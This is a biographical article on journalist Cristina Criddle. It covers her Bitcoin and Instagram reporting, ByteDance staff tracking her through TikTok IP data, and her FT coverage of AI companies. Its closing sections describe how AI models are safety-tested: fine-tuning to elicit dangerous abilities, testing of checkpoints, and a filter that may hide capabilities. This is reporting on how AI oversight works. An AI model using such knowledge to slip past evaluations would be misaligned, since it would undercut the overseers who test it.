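# Cristina Criddle: a technology reporter's career from the BBC to the Financial Times

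## Early career and technology reporting at the BBC, to 2022

Cristina Criddle is a British journalist who covers artificial intelligence for the Financial Times from San Francisco. She previously reported on technology for the newspaper in London and, before that, for the BBC.

In 2022, employees of ByteDance, then TikTok's Chinese parent company, tracked Criddle through her cat's TikTok account to try to find her sources, according to a speaking agency's biography, Speakers Associates' *Cristina Criddle* (2024). Two years later, the FT moved her to San Francisco to cover West Coast AI start-ups and their dealings with regulators, as Roush (2024) reported in *FT expands its San Francisco operation*.

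A reporter's beat is the subject or group of companies an editor assigns them to cover. Criddle's beat is now generative AI, software that produces text, images, video or code in response to a request. The best-known example is ChatGPT. The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called AI labs.

### From Liverpool to the BBC

Criddle studied history and politics at the University of Liverpool and started out in student journalism. According to Talking Biz News, a trade site about business journalists, she was at The Tab Liverpool, part of a network of student news sites, from its launch in 2012. She was features editor and editor there, though the order is unclear. Her CV also lists work at Sky, ITV, the Evening Standard and the Huffington Post, but the dates of that work and the year she graduated are missing.

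The only available dates for her first national jobs come from advertising copy by another speakers' agency. Cyber Security Speakers' *Cristina Criddle* lists her as joining the Telegraph in 2015 and the BBC in 2017. Those dates are consistent with her being a student journalist in 2012, but no announcement from either employer is available to confirm them.

*Cristina Criddle*, a profile on the membership site Live Forever Club last updated on 18 March 2021, lists her work for the Today programme (Radio 4's morning news show), BBC Breakfast on television, the regional service BBC South East, and BBC Podcasts. She both produced and reported, and her agents mention interviews with Prince Charles and Angelina Jolie. By March 2021 she was a technology reporter for BBC News while still covering regional news for BBC London. It is uncertain exactly when technology became her beat, but she was writing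 about it online by February of that year.

On 17 March 2021, Criddle reported on a Google bedside device that uses a radar sensor to detect a sleeper's movements and produce a personal sleep report. Her story also covered fears about privacy. Her February story about Bitcoin drew a rebuttal.

### Bitcoin and Argentina

In *Bitcoin consumes 'more electricity than Argentina'*, Criddle (2021) reported a Cambridge University analysis suggesting that Bitcoin uses more electricity in a year than Argentina. At the time, the electric car maker Tesla had bought $1.5bn of Bitcoin and planned to accept it as payment, and critics questioned how this was consistent with the company's green reputation.

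Bitcoin needs electricity because of the way it keeps its accounts. No bank holds the ledger. Instead, computers around the world race to add the next block of transactions by guessing at a number that satisfies a set rule, and the winner collects new bitcoin. People call this mining. Anyone can see how fast the blocks appear and how hard the puzzle is at the time, and can work out from that roughly how many guesses the whole network makes each second. Nobody can see the machines, though, and a new machine spends far less energy on each guess than an old one. The annual total is:

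guesses per second × energy per guess × seconds in a year

So a great deal hangs on which machines the miners are running.

The Cambridge Bitcoin Electricity Consumption Index, the source of the figure, assumes that miners pay $0.05 per kilowatt-hour and that nobody runs a machine that costs more in electricity than it earns. A machine that draws three kilowatts would cost 15 cents an hour to run, so the model includes it if it earns 20 cents' worth of bitcoin an hour and excludes it if it earns 10. The index then calculates the energy per guess from the mix of machines that remain.

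If power costs eight cents instead, the same machine costs 24 cents an hour to run and drops out even at the higher earnings. The remaining machines are more efficient on average, so the estimate falls. A rise in the price of bitcoin increases the estimate, because old, inefficient machines become profitable again. The price had quadrupled during 2020 and had passed $44,000 when ZME Science's *Bitcoin now consumes more energy than Argentina* covered the same research.

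The index stood at 121.36 terawatt-hours a year (a terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours). IFLScience's *Bitcoin mining now uses more electricity than Argentina* called this a "best-guess estimate" and ranked Bitcoin 30th in the world if counted as a country, just behind Norway. Argentina used 121 terawatt-hours.

That is a margin of 0.36 terawatt-hours, or 0.3%, which the Bitcoin network would use in about 26 hours. The Argentine figure is a whole number, so the actual value could be anywhere between 120.5 and 121.5, a range that includes Bitcoin's total. It was therefore impossible to tell from these numbers which of the two used more. "About as much as Argentina" would have been safe, provided the Cambridge model was roughly right.

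Whether Bitcoin used more electricity than Argentina depended on the estimate. When the technology news site Verdict published a critique of the BBC story and others like it, the Cambridge figure had reached about 128 terawatt-hours, 6% more than Argentina's consumption, while the economist Alex de Vries put the total at 79.6, a third less than Argentina's. The gap between the two estimates was more than 130 times the margin on which the BBC headline was based.

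Verdict mainly objected to the word "energy" in the BBC headline, which it quoted as saying that Bitcoin used more energy than Argentina. That claim was wrong. Countries get most of their energy from burning gas, oil and coal directly for heating, transport and industry, and a smaller part from electricity. Argentina's total energy supply in 2018 was about 930 terawatt-hours, more than seven times what Bitcoin used. The BBC later changed the headline, and the version surviving in a library catalogue uses "electricity". It is unknown whether Criddle or an editor chose the first wording.

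The slip was common. ZME Science made it in a headline, and IFLScience put Bitcoin's consumption at almost 0.5% of the world's energy production. That figure only makes sense as a share of electricity, because half a percent of the world energy total that Verdict cites (167,000 terawatt-hours) would be 835 terawatt-hours, about seven times the Cambridge estimate.

Verdict then argued, less convincingly, that mining is nothing to worry about next to steel or aluminium because it uses less than a thousandth of the world's energy. Almost any activity looks small beside the world's energy use, and a thousandth is a lot for one currency. Verdict also thought Bitcoin might replace mining with a method that needs far less power, on the mistaken grounds that Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, had already done so. Ethereum didn't stop mining until September 2022.

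An electricity total is a poor guide to carbon emissions, which depend on how the miners' power stations make the electricity. The critique is right on this point, which applies to all country comparisons.

### *The Instagram Effect*

Criddle's best-known BBC project was the documentary *The Instagram Effect*. The hour-long film first aired on 7 February 2022 on BBC Three, the broadcaster's channel for younger viewers, according to the entry *The Instagram Effect* (2022) on TheTVDB, a user-edited database.

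Criddle was probably a producer of the BBC's *The Instagram Effect* (2022), though the listings differ. A mirror copy of the BBC programme page for a 47-minute version, broadcast in May 2022, lists her as producer, Erica Jenkin as director and Mike Radford as executive producer. Criddle's own conference biography, HubSpot's *Cristina Criddle*, also includes the film among her BBC work as a producer. A second BBC listing has Jenkin as both director and producer, and TV Guide's *The Instagram Effect*, for a repeat in June 2025, lists no producer. It is unclear how Criddle and Jenkin divided the work.

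The film grew out of a leak of internal research at Facebook, Instagram's owner (soon renamed Meta), which the Wall Street Journal reported in September 2021. A slide from 2019 read, "We make body-image issues worse for one in three teenage girls". On another, teenagers blamed Instagram for increased anxiety and depression. The BBC's *Facebook Under Fire Over Secret Teen Research* reported Instagram's response that the research showed its "commitment to understanding complex and difficult issues". Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who had also worked on ranking systems at Google and Pinterest, leaked the documents. BBC Nordic's *The Instagram Effect* bills the film as the first documentary on the app's effects since Haugen's disclosures.

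Haugen appears in it alongside former Instagram and Facebook staff, many of them speaking on camera for the first time. They go through the decisions that shaped the app, starting with Facebook's purchase of Instagram in 2012. Three British users then describe what the app did to them:

- Lauren Black, a fashion influencer, went from 30,000 followers to 100,000 in a short time and was soon on Instagram for 13 hours a day. She thought that changing herself would win her more followers, and developed an eating disorder that steadily got worse.
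- Chenade had a Brazilian butt lift, one of the most dangerous cosmetic operations there is, and promoted it to her followers. She regretted it soon after.
- Abby, who was home-schooled, went to Instagram for comfort and fell in with communities that encourage self-harm and discourage recovery.

The software that decides what each person sees links the two halves of the film. Beecham, in *The Instagram Effect*, a review for the magazine Stylist, quoted a former Instagram employee who said that a search as innocent as "healthy eating" could lead to material that treats thinness as a duty. Haugen had made a similar point on 25 October 2021, telling the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on the draft Online Safety Bill that algorithms push people looking for healthy recipes towards anorexia content (*Consideration of government's draft Online Safety Bill*, 2021).

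Haugen blamed engagement-based ranking, in which software first shows users the posts it predicts will get the most reaction. Extreme posts tend to get more reaction than mild ones, so someone who lingers on diet advice sees more of it, and in stronger forms. Haugen told the committee that Facebook "never set out to prioritise polarising and divisive content" and called this a side effect of other choices.

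The film also claims that Instagram relies on AI to handle harmful posts, and that the AI misses many of them because it lacks nuance. An example from Haugen's evidence to the committee, about hate speech on Facebook, shows how a company can make such a system look better than it is. The company reported a figure of 97%, which was the share of *removed* posts that software had found. Haugen put the share of all hate speech that the software caught at 3% to 5%. If users put up 1,000 hateful posts, the software removes 32, and one more is removed after a user complains, the company can truthfully report 97% while 967 posts stay up.

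Meta responded to the film by saying that its own research showed most users have a positive experience on the platform. An Instagram spokesperson added that the company had spent about $5bn on safety and security in the previous year. The first reply doesn't answer the criticism, since an app can seriously harm a minority of users even if most enjoy it. Haugen had already dismissed the kind of argument made in the second, telling the committee that it did not matter if Facebook spent $14bn a year on safety when the real question was whether it should be spending $25bn. Her point about incentives is fair, but she offered no calculation to show that $25bn was the right amount.

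The case against Instagram had weaknesses too. The "one in three" figure comes from a survey in which 32% of teenage girls said that when they already felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. The girls' own view of the app is worth taking seriously, but it doesn't measure what would have happened to them without it. Haugen goes much further in the film, saying that "teenagers are killing themselves because of Instagram", which a survey about body image can't establish. Three users' stories can't show how common their experience is either. They are better evidence of how the harm comes about, and on that point they fit what the former staff said about the app's design.

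### The move to the Financial Times

Criddle had left the BBC before the film aired. The FT was adding to its technology desk in the autumn of 2021. On 26 October, Ahmed (2021) reported Natasha Bernal's arrival from Wired UK in *FT hires Bernal as deputy tech news editor*. Agility PR's *UK & Ireland (Archive November 29)* (2021), a round-up of media jobs dated 28 November, includes Criddle's appointment as technology reporter.

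November 2021 is therefore the best date for her move to the FT, but it is not certain. Talking Biz News reported that she "started on Monday", but the surviving copy of its notice is undated, and round-ups like Agility PR's can run some weeks behind. Speakers Associates says she spent three years at the FT in London before San Francisco. That figure must be rounded up, because less than two and a half years passed between November 2021 and the announcement of her transfer in March 2024.

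## Reporting on TikTok, and ByteDance's access to Criddle's data, 2022 to 2024

Criddle had been at the FT for about seven months when she began a series of stories on how TikTok treated its staff in London. In an FT essay that The Irish Times reprinted as *TikTok spied on me. Why?*, she describes meeting one of her sources at a restaurant in the spring of 2022. The woman had spent weeks deciding whether to come forward and was visibly nervous. She said managers had set her unachievable targets and shouted at her when she spoke up, and that she sometimes worked 18-hour shifts to stay in touch with colleagues in China.

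### The staff of TikTok Shop

Criddle wrote her story within a week of that lunch. It was about TikTok Shop, which had opened in the UK the previous October and sells goods through the app, often in live broadcasts. In *TikTok Shop's troubled UK expansion*, Criddle (2022) reported that at least 20 members of the London ecommerce team, around half of the original staff, had left since the launch.

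Ten current and former members of the department spoke to the FT anonymously. Team members said they often had to work more than 12 hours a day because calls with China were early and livestreams sold best in the evening. In internal messages, pictures of people working into the early hours were celebrated as "commitment". Several employees went off sick with stress, and managers demoted some staff or took away their clients after they had been on leave.

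The most widely repeated detail was a remark by Joshua Ma, the ByteDance executive who ran TikTok's ecommerce business in Europe. At a dinner that year, he told London staff that as a "capitalist" he "didn't believe" companies should offer maternity leave.

TikTok replied that its UK policy included 30 weeks of paid maternity leave. It also said that employees sometimes had to work flexibly to "match customer use patterns" and that it wanted this to be the exception. Neither answer contradicts the story. A company can have a decent policy and an executive who dislikes it, and TikTok came close to conceding that staff worked late evenings. It is harder to tell how typical the worst experiences were, since unhappy staff are the most likely to talk to a reporter. The number of departures is better evidence of a problem because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the culture.

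TikTok told staff on 8 June that Ma had "stepped back" while it investigated. Patrick Nommensen, who had led the UK launch, took over temporarily, according to Morris (2022), in *TikTok senior exec will 'step back' after saying he 'didn't believe' companies*. Ma seems to have kept a job at the company. According to a garbled repost of a later FT story on the site hallonews, TikTok confirmed that it had finished the investigation and taken disciplinary action, and Ma moved to a new, undisclosed role. In the repost, Ma also resigns, which doesn't fit the rest and may be a mangled version of "stepped down".

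The same repost covers what some staff called a "kill list" of London colleagues whom leaders wanted to push out. People at the company told the FT that the list had at least a dozen names. TikTok said it could find no such list and would not condone one.

TikTok's relations with Criddle were tense by then. After the Ma story, someone at the company shared a document proposing that TikTok Shop censor words including "Financial Times", "maternity" and "toxic". The Daily Beast's *TikTok Weighed Censoring Shopping Platform After Damaging Report About Its Exec* quoted TikTok as saying the idea "was never under consideration".

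### How ByteDance employees used the data

ByteDance was also worried about leaks to reporters other than Criddle. In June 2022 Emily Baker-White, then a reporter at BuzzFeed News, used recordings of 80 internal meetings to show that employees in China had repeatedly accessed American users' data. That summer, members of ByteDance's Internal Audit and Risk Control department began looking for whoever was talking to the press.

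Most large companies have a department like this to investigate fraud and misconduct. *TikTok team accused of spying had a history of employee complaints* (Matsakis, 2023) reports that ByteDance's department employed former police and other law enforcement officials and had unusually wide powers. Charles Bahr, who worked for TikTok in Berlin, told Matsakis that investigators had interviewed him half a dozen times over nine months. Documents he provided showed that his manager had not known about the investigation.

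The team needed the reporters' TikTok accounts before it could look for their sources. Criddle's account was in the name of her cat, Buffy. It had about 170 followers and 20 videos, and its description gave neither her name nor her job, BBC News reported in *TikTok tracked UK journalist via her cat's account*. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, told the BBC that "someone had to do some extra digging" to connect the cat to Criddle, which makes an accident very unlikely.

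Next, the team took the IP addresses from which the account had connected and compared them with those that employees' accounts had used. An IP address is a number that identifies an internet connection and roughly indicates its location. Baker-White, whose data the team also took, explained in *TikTok was scared and freaked out*, an interview with the German site netzpolitik.org, that a match can show that two people have used the same Wi-Fi, for example in a café or a library.

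Suppose that Buffy's account connects from a café's address, 203.0.113.25, at 1.10pm on a Tuesday, and a TikTok employee's account connects from the same address ten minutes later. This could lead an investigator to think the two users had lunch together even if they sat at separate tables and never met, because everyone on the café's Wi-Fi usually shares one public address. Mobile networks also put many phones behind a single address, so two strangers in different parts of a city can match.

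The more employees the team checks, the more false matches it will get. If a company checks 500 people, and each has a 1% chance of matching the reporter by coincidence over a summer, about five innocent people will match. Even if the real source matches too, an investigator who picks one of the six at random has a one in six chance of being right. Checking only people already under suspicion reduces the number of false matches, but it misses any source who wasn't suspected.

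The lack of a match also proves little, because a source can leave their phone at home. Baker-White said that she brings pen and paper, and no devices, when she meets sources.

ByteDance said that the search identified nobody. Hong Kong Free Press, in an AFP report, attributed this partly to IP addresses showing only an approximate location. That can't be the whole explanation, because a match suggests that two phones shared a connection even if nobody can locate it.

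According to the company, the employees looked up records that TikTok already held about Criddle's account, though some descriptions make the episode sound like phone hacking. ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group, introduced a podcast interview with her by saying that rogue employees had tracked her phone. ByteDance and TikTok officials also said that the data was historical, so the team could see where people had been but wasn't following them live. This was still intrusive, because anyone who opens an app several times a day leaves a trail of IP addresses. Criddle told the BBC that hers would have covered holidays and evenings with friends. She didn't know how long the tracking had lasted or how often it had happened.

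### From denial to admission

On 20 October 2022 Baker-White, by then at Forbes, reported that a ByteDance team had planned to use TikTok to monitor the locations of specific American citizens. TikTok attacked the story the same day. It said that it did not collect precise GPS locations from US users and that TikTok "has never been used to 'target'" journalists, activists, public figures or members of the US government (Gizmodo, 2022).

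The company's point about GPS was irrelevant, since the Forbes story never mentioned GPS and the team used IP addresses. The broader denial was false, because the audit team had already looked up Criddle's and Baker-White's data that summer. Whoever wrote the denial may not have known this, but the company made a categorical statement before it had investigated.

ByteDance's legal compliance team and an outside law firm then investigated the Forbes claims, and on 22 December the general counsel, Erich Andersen, emailed the results to staff. The Verge's *TikTok's parent company accessed the data of US journalists* (2022) printed the email in full, along with messages from ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, and TikTok's, Shou Chew. Andersen wrote that a few members of the audit department had "misused their authority" in a "misguided plan". Liang blamed "the misconduct of a few individuals",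 and Chew "the poorly conceived acts of a few people".

Criddle learned of it that evening from a TikTok PR director, who rang "as a courtesy" to say that the New York Times had just published something she ought to read. The call lasted less than a minute. Criddle read the story and rang back, and the director then confirmed that Criddle was one of the journalists. The first call must have come on 22 December, a day earlier than the BBC says, because The Verge was citing the FT on the tracking of Criddle by 8.55pm London time that day.

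Reports differed on how many journalists the team had targeted. ByteDance admitted targeting two, Criddle and Baker-White, along with a small number of people connected to them on TikTok. Forbes counted three of its own reporters, Baker-White, Katharine Schwab and Richard Nieva, all of whom had worked at BuzzFeed until that summer. Adding Criddle to Forbes's count gives the "at least four" in Reporters Without Borders' *RSF says ByteDance must provide clear, detailed explanations about its spying on* (2023). ByteDance said that its inquiry had not concluded that Schwab and Nieva were affected, but that it would re-examine the raw data.

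The FT reported that one person had resigned and ByteDance had fired three others, in an article that Free Malaysia Today reprinted as *TikTok admits tracking FT journalist in leak investigation* (2022). ByteDance then corrected itself and said it had fired all four, two in China and two in the US, according to *ByteDance inquiry finds employees obtained data of U.S. TikTok users* (2022), a New York Times report in the Star Tribune.

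"A few individuals" was accurate as a number but left out how senior some of them were. According to Baker-White, there had been a few bad apples, but "also a few bad apple bosses". Those who left included Song Ye, who ran audit and risk control for all of ByteDance and reported to Liang, and Chris Lepitak, TikTok's head of internal audit.

### ByteDance's changes and Criddle's questions

ByteDance told the BBC that it "deeply regrets" the breach and was "committed to ensuring this never happens again". Andersen's email set out several changes. The audit department lost all access to user data and would regain it only for a specific need, such as a fraud case, and under company rules. ByteDance's finance chief, Julie Gao, took over the department. Investigations moved to the legal compliance team, and ByteDance promised a new council to oversee them.

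Removing the access was the most useful of these measures because it didn't depend on anyone's good judgement. Much of the rest of the company's defence concerned American users. TikTok was moving their data to servers run by the US company Oracle and limiting access to a separate American team, which would not have protected an account in London. For Europe and the UK, Chew could point only to an unfinished project built around a new data centre in Dublin.

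Three weeks after ByteDance's admission, Reporters Without Borders urged the company to publish the findings of its inquiry and give details of the new safeguards. The FT called spying on reporters "completely unacceptable" and said it would investigate before deciding on a formal response.

Criddle gave her account in May 2023, in the FT essay and the BBC interview. She had sent ByteDance 15 questions, asking for the dates and times of the tracking, exactly what data the employees had taken and what they had done with it. She also asked how staff in China could have seen it when TikTok had always described their access as highly restricted, and why the company had taken so long to tell her. She wrote in the essay that ByteDance never fully answered.

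By then she used her old phone only to open TikTok for work. When she switched it on one day in February 2023, she received a verification code she hadn't requested. She checked which devices were logged in to her account and found an iPhone that wasn't hers. TikTok couldn't explain it, but said it had found no inappropriate access in January or February.

This is worrying but doesn't point clearly to ByteDance. An unrequested code suggests that somebody was trying to log in, and that could be anyone who had her password. The audit team had not needed to log in to Buffy's account the previous summer because it could look up the records from inside the company. Still, only TikTok could trace the iPhone, and "did not identify" doesn't explain whose phone it was.

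Although the tracking failed, it made Criddle's job more difficult. She wrote that for a while she felt on edge whenever she met or spoke to new sources. She told the BBC that she now had to warn sources about possible risks to their safety and make sure that nobody could track her devices. Such a warning gives people who are already nervous about talking to the press a reason to stay silent. Baker-White, by contrast, said the campaign had made her more eager to report on the company.

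The same month, Criddle won the science, environment and technology gold award at the 30 To Watch awards for young British journalists. The organiser, MHP Group (2023), didn't say in its announcement which stories she won it for.

### Investigators and regulators

The US Justice Department opened a criminal investigation in late 2022, according to *DOJ investigating TikTok owners for possible surveillance of US journalists* (Mallin and Barr, 2023). The department's Criminal Division was working with the FBI and federal prosecutors in Virginia. ByteDance said that it would cooperate with any official investigation and that its own investigation was continuing. A congressional committee still understood the case to be open in December 2023.

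Criddle told the BBC that ByteDance might have broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that the UK kept in its own version after Brexit. The BBC summarised the rule as requiring users' active consent, but consent is only one of several legal grounds for using personal data, so its absence wouldn't by itself prove a breach. A better argument is that a company that collects IP addresses to run an app generally can't use them for an incompatible purpose, such as finding a reporter's sources. The law also requires companies to protect data from misuse by their own staff, so blaming rogue employees isn't a complete defence.

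TikTok did receive a £12.7m fine in the UK in April 2023, but for misusing the data of children under 13.

### The case for a forced sale

In Washington the episode became an argument against Chinese ownership of TikTok. Chew testified before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on 23 March 2023. The chair, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, said that TikTok had spied on American journalists and asked whether he could be certain that employees couldn't do the same to other Americans. Chew replied, "I disagree with the characterisation that it is spying," and did not answer yes or no when pressed.

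Chew objected only to the word "spying", since he had already called the conduct "unacceptable" in his December email. But employees had secretly used people's location data to expose their confidential contacts, which most people would call spying.

The House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Documents for the record* (2023) includes Forbes's October and December stories and a paper by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, which used the tracking to argue for a complete ban. Heritage wrote that ByteDance had conceded building "an entire initiative" to monitor at least two US journalists. ByteDance had conceded only a plan by a few employees, aimed at one reporter in the US and one in London. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2023) made a similar mistake in a letter to the FBI that December. It wrote that ByteDance's inquiry had found that employees tracked "multiple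 American journalists", a description that fits Forbes's count but not the inquiry's findings.

How strongly the tracking supported the case for a ban is debatable. It showed that ByteDance employees, some of them in China, could access Western users' data despite TikTok's assurances, and that some were willing to abuse that access. It didn't show that the Chinese government had asked for anything. Matsakis pointed out that the team had targeted the company's own staff and the reporters who covered it, which wasn't what advocates of a ban had been warning about. Baker-White added that China could simply buy data on Americans from commercial brokers. She also thought that ByteDance's employees in China would be unable to refuse a government request, and the tracking showed that they had access to data they could hand over.

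Congress passed a law in April 2024 that barred services such as app stores from distributing or updating TikTok in the US unless ByteDance sold it, as the Congressional Research Service (2024) explains. ByteDance's tracking of Criddle was one of many complaints about the app, and the hearing record and letter can't show how many votes it changed. Criddle had written a year earlier that a total ban seemed unlikely. She was right about the outcome, although Congress came closer to a ban than she expected. In January 2026 ByteDance transferred parts of TikTok's US operations to a new company whose managing investors are Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX, according to Bloomberg Government's *TikTok Seals Deal to Operate in the US After Years of Drama* (2026). Chew joined the new company's board.

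The law rested on the belief that ByteDance controlled TikTok, though TikTok had spent years playing down that control. Baker-White had found the two companies "very, very entwined". Some TikTok employees had ByteDance email addresses and were paid by ByteDance, and some couldn't tell which company a colleague worked for. In April 2024, the month the law passed, Criddle published an FT investigation into ByteDance's control over TikTok. It drew on more than two dozen current and former staff, compared with ten for her first story about TikTok Shop.

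## From social media to AI companies, 2023 to 2025

By the time that investigation appeared, Criddle had been writing about generative AI for at least a year. In April 2023 she reported that Google planned to use it in its advertising business. In June she covered talks between publishers and AI companies about payment for the articles used to train chatbots. Both stories were close to her old beat, since advertising pays for most of social media and publishers had quarrelled with the big platforms for years over who should profit from news. The June story also involved the question of who may train a model on whose work, which came up again a year and a half later with OpenAI as the aggrieved party.

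The FT announced her move from London to San Francisco on 26 March 2024. According to Roush, she became a technology correspondent on a global AI team that Madhumita Murgia, the paper's AI editor, ran from London. Her brief included AI start-ups and how AI was changing other industries. She won a San Francisco Press Award that year, according to her HubSpot biography, but it is unclear for which work.

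Sources give her different job titles, which are probably loose labels for one job. HubSpot calls her "AI Correspondent", while HumanX, a conference held in San Francisco in April 2026, used "Tech Correspondent" and listed her specialisms as AI and social media. The FT's own podcast notes use "technology reporter".

Much of that job is business news. Her scoops in 2025 included OpenAI's plan for a checkout inside ChatGPT and its negotiations with Microsoft, its biggest backer, over the terms of their partnership. OpenAI launched the checkout that September and agreed new terms with Microsoft in October. Four other FT stories from 2024 and 2025 deal with how AI companies behave and are more useful for understanding her later views on AI's risks.

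### Britain's AI Safety Institute

Safety testing means checking a model before release for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and for harmful behaviour. After a summit in November 2023, several AI companies volunteered to let a new British government body, the AI Safety Institute, do some of this testing.

In February 2024 the FT reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were pressing the institute to explain its tests and speed them up. The companies wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a fault. Gale (2024) noted in *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'* that the FT's sources were people "familiar with the process".

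Someone "familiar with the process" could be a company lobbyist or a civil servant, and a lobbyist would have had an obvious reason to make the institute look slow. Still, the companies' questions were reasonable. According to *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*, The Verge Today's copy of a brief in The Verge, the institute already had access to Google's Gemini Ultra before its release, but no policy stopped a company from releasing a model the institute had found risky. Companies could therefore decide for themselves how to respond to any fault the institute found.

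Two days after the FT story, the AI Safety Institute (2024), which then had about two dozen researchers, published an explanation of its approach to testing. The document was probably already in preparation, so the story likely had little to do with it. The institute also acknowledged that it couldn't test "all released models" and would concentrate on the most advanced, according to a Guardian article on the website of the London AI company Faculty.

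The companies complained but didn't walk away. The institute tested 16 models in its first year, while it still had no statutory powers (Hersey, 2024, *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*). It became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. OpenAI later gave it prototypes of unreleased safeguards and versions of models with some guardrails removed, in a collaboration that wasn't tied to any one launch. That is much deeper access than the companies were arguing about in 2024, but they still provide it voluntarily.

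### How companies choose a chatbot's character

In October 2024 Criddle wrote about the teams at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that work on "model behaviour", or how a chatbot comes across to users. Unlike the other three stories, this one relied on named company employees. OODA Loop's *How AI groups are infusing their chatbots with personality* reproduces the story's opening.

A language model learns from a wide range of human writing, so it can imitate almost any kind of speaker. Developers then train it further to favour one character. The companies disagreed about how that character should handle opinions. Google wanted Gemini to "respond with a range of views" only when a user asked for an opinion. OpenAI had instructed ChatGPT to "assume an objective point of view". Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of product model behaviour, said that letting a model try to change a user's mind was "a slippery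 slope".

Anthropic doubted that a model could be fully objective. Amanda Askell, who leads its character training, said, "I would rather be very clear that these models aren't neutral arbiters." Anthropic had trained its chatbot, Claude, to be honest about its beliefs while staying open to other views, a practice it began with the release of Claude 3 that March.

If someone asks whether rent control works, then by these descriptions ChatGPT should lay out the evidence and stop there, while Claude may say which way it leans and admit that it could be wrong. Askell has the stronger argument, because someone has to decide which studies of rent control are strong enough to mention, and a user who believes the answer is neutral has less reason to check it. Jang partly conceded this by saying that defining "objective" was "just a really hard problem on its own". But OpenAI's worry is also serious,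 because a chatbot with millions of users and a slight lean could shift a lot of opinions in the same direction.

The story's main limitation is that interviews with a chatbot's designers show what they intend, not how it behaves at its worst with a lonely user, a subject Criddle took up the following year. The companies have since written down far more of their intentions. By March 2026 Anthropic had an 80-page constitution for Claude, and OpenAI was training its models towards principles such as "be empathetic" and "be rationally optimistic", according to Time (2026). Time also quoted Anthropic's admission that it wouldn't know how to train an assistant that wasn't human-like.

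### DeepSeek and distillation

In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as leading American ones and had reportedly cost far less to build. The release alarmed technology investors. On 29 January the FT reported that OpenAI had evidence that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's models to train a competitor.

The alleged method was distillation, in which a developer sends a strong AI model a large number of questions, saves the answers, and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. At one cent each, 500,000 worked solutions to maths problems would cost $5,000, far less than paying mathematicians to write them. The weaker model can come close to the stronger one on the kinds of task the examples cover, though it doesn't become a copy of it.

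Distillation is common and often innocent: companies use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. OpenAI objected because its terms of service forbid customers to use its output to develop competing models. The opening of the FT story, reproduced in OODA Loop's *OpenAI says it has evidence China's DeepSeek used its model*, was more cautious than its headline. It said OpenAI had seen "some evidence of 'distillation'", which it suspected came from DeepSeek. OpenAI declined to give details.

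The day before, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" against DeepSeek but had not described any, according to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data*. That week, OpenAI itself said only that DeepSeek "may have" used its output inappropriately and that it was still reviewing the signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI says DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output* (2025). The company's suspicion was worth reporting, but the headline alone made the matter seem closer to settled than OpenAI considered it.

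OpenAI's evidence most likely came from its own account records. These could show that a group of accounts had asked an unusual number of questions and saved the answers, and payment details or IP addresses might link the accounts to DeepSeek. But they couldn't show what happened to the answers afterwards. A resemblance between the two companies' models is even weaker evidence, because any developer that trains on the web will accidentally include some of the many texts ChatGPT wrote.

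Proving the allegation would require DeepSeek's training data or a witness from inside the company. Even then, it would be hard to say how much of R1's ability came from OpenAI and how much from DeepSeek's own engineering. This matters because the political argument was about whether China had caught up by itself, and proof that DeepSeek used some of OpenAI's output wouldn't settle that.

OpenAI was also in an awkward position because it had trained its own models on other people's writing, and the publishers in Criddle's June 2023 story wanted payment for that use. The cases differ legally, since OpenAI was relying on a contract its customers had accepted and the publishers mostly on copyright. Even so, publishers might understandably have had little sympathy for OpenAI.

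### OpenAI's shorter safety tests

On 11 April 2025 the FT reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days. The subject was part of Criddle's beat, but her byline is unconfirmed because reports repeating the story credit the newspaper without naming a reporter.

The story cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) describes all eight as OpenAI staff or outside testers. OpenAI was about to release o3, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering, and some testers had less than a week to test it. They had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023.

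Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* quotes several of the complaints. One person who knew the o3 tests said, "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important," and called the new pace "reckless". Another source said that testers had found some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities only two months into their work. Testers who need two months to find a danger will miss it in a week unless their methods have become much faster.

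The testers also had two technical complaints, which The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* sets out most fully.

One was about fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on specialised material. A tester might fine-tune a model on virology papers and then ask it for help with a dangerous virus. The aim is to find out what a determined criminal could get from the model, which may be much more than an ordinary user gets. These tests are slow and need specially made data and outside experts. OpenAI had promised such tests but had run them only on older, less capable models. Its safety report on o3-mini, a smaller model released that January, gave a fine-tuning result for the older GPT-4o and none for the newer models. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* claimed that OpenAI no longer rigorously tested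 for biological weapons risks at all, which goes further than The Decoder's account.

The other complaint was about checkpoints, the versions of a model that developers save during training. Testers often examined a checkpoint while OpenAI was still working on the model, so OpenAI could release a version that nobody had tested. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff called this bad practice.

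An outside test of o3-mini shows how the problem arises. *Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini* (2025) found a trial version safer than OpenAI's earlier models. But the researchers thought a filter that blocked some of their questions might have helped, and they didn't know whether OpenAI would keep it. They advised OpenAI to repeat those questions if it removed the filter. The result is only partly relevant to the FT's story, because a model that refuses harmful requests may still have dangerous abilities.

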